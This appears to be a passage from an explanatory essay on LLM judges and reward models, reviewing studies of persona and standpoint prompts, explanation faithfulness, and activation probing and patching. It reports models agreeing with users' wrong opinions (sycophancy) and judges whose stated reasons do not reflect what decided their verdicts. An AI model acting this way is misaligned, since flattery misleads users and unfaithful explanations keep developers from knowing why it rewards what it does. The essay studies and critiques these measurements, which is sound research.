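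A judge can also mention something that has little effect. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on ELI5 and Gemma in 25%, but the shifts were only −3 and 0 points. A judge could likewise discuss Tom in every critique without any effect on the scores.

The experiment probably makes judges look less frank than they would be in a typical generative reward model. Its output format required the judge to choose an answer before giving a reason. The prompt for factual answers also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, so it could give a reason without mentioning the author.

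Standpoints raise a different problem, because the prompt openly asks for them. A judge told to take Tom's side will write about Tom whether or not his side decides the verdict. How much a developer should learn from such a critique depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{critique discusses Tom} \mid \text{his side decided})}{P(\text{critique discusses Tom} \mid \text{his side did not decide})}$$

Suppose the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.90 (invented numbers). Their ratio is about 1.09, so a developer who was 50% confident that Tom's side had decided the verdict should become only 52% confident. A critique written from the user's side is equally weak evidence that the user's side decided the verdict.

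### Whether personas change the reasons more than the verdicts

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examines cases where the explanation changed but the verdict didn't. Five small open models compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was better. The researchers labeled one summary as coming from a language model and the other as coming from an older program.

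The researchers represented the content of each explanation as a list of numbers. To measure how much the explanations changed, they compared the directions of the lists using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They rescaled the result so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant the greatest possible change. When misleading labels did not change the verdict, the explanations still changed by 0.75 to 0.81.

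That figure is hard to take literally because it implies a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which would be strange for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, and explanations of unchanged verdicts moved by a more plausible 0.14 to 0.18. Some of that change is legitimate, since a judge may reasonably mention the padding.

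Making the judge go through a list of criteria first didn't help in the padding test. Its explanations moved by 0.22 to 0.28, and its verdicts also followed the padding more often. Explanations moved by only 0.08 to 0.11 under a stricter procedure, in which the judge wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, could not edit them afterwards, and then scored the summaries from the notes alone.

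The locked notes also made verdicts steadier. When the researchers showed a judge false labels and then revealed the true ones, it changed 76% to 85% of its verdicts under the ordinary prompt, but only 5% to 22% with locked notes. With no labels, the judge with locked notes called 82% to 94% of the near-identical pairs a tie, while the ordinary judge almost never did. Much of the improvement may therefore come from calling ties, which was correct for these pairs but would give a reward model nothing to train on.

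Personas are closer to standpoints than labels are. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas with various backgrounds, classify texts, and list the words that supported each classification. The researchers measured agreement between the personas using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The hate-speech figures compare personas with different political views, and the others compare personas with twelve combinations of age, gender and ethnicity.

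| Task | GPT-OSS-120B: labels | Cited words | Mistral-Medium: labels | Cited words | Qwen3-32B: labels | Cited words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

On the common-sense and sentiment tasks, the personas agreed more about the label than about the words they pointed to, which fits the suspicion that a persona mainly changes the justification. In two of the three models, political personas judging hate speech showed the opposite pattern, pointing to much the same words but disagreeing about how serious those words were. Agreement on labels and agreement on individual words are not strictly comparable, so only large gaps between them are meaningful.

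The prose varied far more across personas than the cited words did. On a standard reading-ease scale, where higher is easier, Mistral's reasoning averaged 86.5 when it judged as someone with no formal education and 28.3 when it judged as someone with higher education. In one example, GPT-OSS judged a post mocking how white South Africans look in swimming costumes. As the uneducated persona, it wrote "I ain't never been to school much" and called the post offensive. As the educated persona, it wrote about power dynamics and called the post hate speech. As a right-wing persona, it called the post normal.

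These changes of verdict don't show that the model represented anyone. Where the researchers had labels from real groups, a matching persona didn't significantly improve GPT-OSS or Mistral in most comparisons, and it often made Qwen3 worse. Eleven of the 21 single-trait personas made Mistral more accurate on hate speech, but a general push towards leniency could explain the gain. Mistral had been too severe to begin with, and the most accurate personas were also less likely to flag harmless posts. These personas were nearly the same whichever group a post was about. None of the personas significantly improved any model's choice of words.

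### Opinions, expertise and grammatical person inside a model

Researchers can examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes a prompt, as well as its text. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used activations to study sycophancy. They asked seven small open models multiple-choice questions and added a user's opinion, which was always wrong. On average, the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time. In some prompts the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert. The claimed level changed the agreement rate by less than 5 points in six models and by 7 points in Pythia-6.9B.

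To see how two of the models represented these prompts internally, the researchers took activations from a late layer and applied *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the few directions along which data vary most. When plotted along these directions, prompts with only an opinion formed one cluster, and those with the three levels of expertise overlapped in another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average positions of the expertise groups had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997 with one another and −0.955 to −0.998 with the opinion-only group. The paper concludes that the models respond to opinions and don't encode expertise.

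The clusters support only a weaker claim, because every expertise prompt also stated the opinion. The plot therefore compares prompts that state an opinion with prompts that state an opinion and describe the user. The added description alone could explain the separation.

The scores near −1 are also less striking than they look. PCA first subtracts the overall average, so with four groups of equal size, the average positions must add up to zero:

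$$c_{\text{opinion}} = -\,(c_{\text{beginner}} + c_{\text{intermediate}} + c_{\text{expert}})$$

If the three expertise groups point in similar directions, the opinion-only group must point in the opposite direction, even if it is very close to them. The paper computed its scores for grammatical person from PCA coordinates, and the scores here closely match what that method would produce.

Overlap in such a plot doesn't show that expertise is absent, either, because a smaller difference could lie along a direction the plot leaves out. The paper's results suggest that such a difference exists. When the researchers put the opinion in the third person ("A professor of computer science ... and they believe ..."), expertise mattered more in several models. The table shows how often three of them agreed with the wrong opinion.

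| Model | "I", beginner | "I", expert | "They", beginner | "They", expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |

With third-person wording, four of the seven models agreed with experts 6 to 11 points more often than with beginners, so those four must encode some difference between experts and beginners.

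The finding on grammatical person is more robust. Changing the person lowered agreement in every model at every level of expertise, by 16 points on average. In Llama, first- and third-person prompts had similar effects on the activations until about layer 24 of 32. After that, first-person opinions moved the activations further from those produced by a prompt with no opinion. The activations for the two versions also formed separate clusters, and the cosine similarity between the first- and third-person experts was −0.04.

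This makes it more plausible that calling one speaker "Me" shifts blame because of how models process the first person, not only because the label looks odd. But "I" in these prompts referred to a user with an opinion. The researchers never told the model to judge as that user, and a model might treat "I believe" and "you are Tom" quite differently.

To test for causation, they used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Copying activations from a prompt without an opinion into a run with one cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap induced sycophancy. But they patched layer 32, Llama's last, where the answer is almost determined. The result confirms that the answer passes through that layer but gives little evidence about where the opinion took effect.

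### Ratings of emotions from the inside and the outside

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) also compares first- and third-person prompts, but it infers how models represent emotions from their ratings rather than their activations. Eight models rated 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions. They rated each situation on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took, first as if it had happened to them and then as if it had happened to "a person".

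The overall arrangement barely changed. From both positions, the models kept different emotions further apart than people did and gave more uniform ratings within each emotion. The third person slightly strengthened this pattern, so it didn't make the models more like people.

Some individual ratings did change across the 255 combinations of 15 emotions and 17 scales. Four models showed no significant change on any combination, Gemini 3.7 Flash changed on one, DeepSeek R1 and Phi-4 on ten each, and Muse Glimmer 30B on 38. In all 21 changes on the two effort scales, the models rated a situation as less demanding when it happened to someone else. DeepSeek R1 and Muse Glimmer also rated situations involving contempt as less unpleasant when they happened to someone else.

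If this carries over to judging, a judge asked to predict Tom's reaction might underestimate how badly Anna's message would affect him. This would depend on the model, and half of the models tested showed no sign of the effect.

Telling a model that it had a certain personality, such as disagreeable or anxious, changed many more of the ratings than grammatical person did. It also moved the ratings further from those of the human participants in 81% of the combinations of model and personality. This shift isn't necessarily an error, because a disagreeable person should differ from the average participant.

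### Reading and editing the activations of judges

In 2026, several groups applied these methods to LLM judges. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse: that someone can decode a preference from a judge's activations, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used that information to reach its verdict. Their experiments support the first two and leave the third open.

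The researchers decoded preferences with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict human choices from a judge's activations. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the answer that looks better is worse, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human label only 45.6% of the time, while the probe matched it 84.6% of the time. Part of the probe's accuracy came from simple features, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the effects of length and other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, against 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels.

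A judge's activations can contain information about the better answer that its verdict doesn't reflect. The advantage was small or absent on benchmarks where length poorly predicted which answer humans chose, and it disappeared in two tests where judges scored single answers against a rubric.

To study causation, the researchers edited the activations of 41 judges. An edit could typically reverse the verdict starting 58% of the way through the network, but the researchers couldn't read the verdict directly from the activations until 91%. Disabling a few components reduced the preference for answers in a particular position by 33% to 54%, while disabling random ones reduced it by about 3%. Removing a direction linked to length eliminated the preference for longer answers but didn't bring the verdicts closer to the human labels.

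A popular shortcut estimates how much each component contributes without disabling it. These estimates correlated only weakly (0.31) with the effects of actually disabling the components. Anyone claiming to have found the part of a judge that represents Tom would therefore need to test the claim by intervening on that part.

*Beyond Scores* (2026), which studies judges of summaries, gives a formula for such an intervention that would suit standpoints. With X as the judge's output, such as its log-odds, the effect of copying activations from Tom's run into the default run would be

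$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{default}}}{X_{\text{Tom}} - X_{\text{default}}}$$

If the log-odds of picking the message are 1.5 by default, −0.5 as Tom and 0.3 after the patch, the effect is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6. The copied activations would then account for 60% of the standpoint's effect on the verdict. Repeating the patch with activations from a placebo persona would show how much of this came from playing any role at all.

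*Beyond Scores* applies the formula to altered texts. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) identifies activation directions that correspond to scoring biases and uses them to cause and counter those biases. Mukherjee and Sitaram also didn't vary the judge's standpoint. These studies provide methods for examining standpoints more than evidence about them.

### Why a distinct internal state does not settle the question

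Any change to a prompt, even to its punctuation, changes a model's activations somewhere, and any change in the verdict's probabilities must come from a change in activations. Finding only that the judge's activations differ when it judges as Tom is therefore almost uninformative. A separate cluster of activations is a stronger finding, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a faithful change.

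A judge could represent Tom well without having a separate cluster for him. If the prompt states his wishes, the judge might process them the same way it processes any other criterion, such as brevity or tone. The relevant differences might also be small and spread over many directions, in which case they wouldn't show up in a plot of the two largest directions.

The sycophancy experiment shows that two kinds of prompt can form separate clusters in a model's internal representations without producing much difference in behaviour. Opinion-only prompts and prompts with a stated expertise level formed clearly separate clusters in the two models examined. Yet across all seven models, average agreement with the wrong opinion was 63.7% for opinion-only prompts and 62.0% for prompts with stated expertise.

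A cluster that affects the verdict could still represent a stereotype of Tom. Patching its activations into another run might reliably reverse the verdict, but the activations don't show whether the real Tom would agree.

A probe could help if a developer trained it on real choices. The developer would collect verdicts from people in Tom's position and use them to train two probes, one on the judge's activations under the default prompt and one on its activations under Tom's prompt. If the probe for Tom's prompt predicted new choices better, the standpoint would have made information about these people easier to recover. If the judge's own verdicts also improved, that information would have affected the reward. If only the probe improved, the judge's activations would contain information about people like Tom that its scores don't reflect, and the developer could train on the probe's output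 instead.
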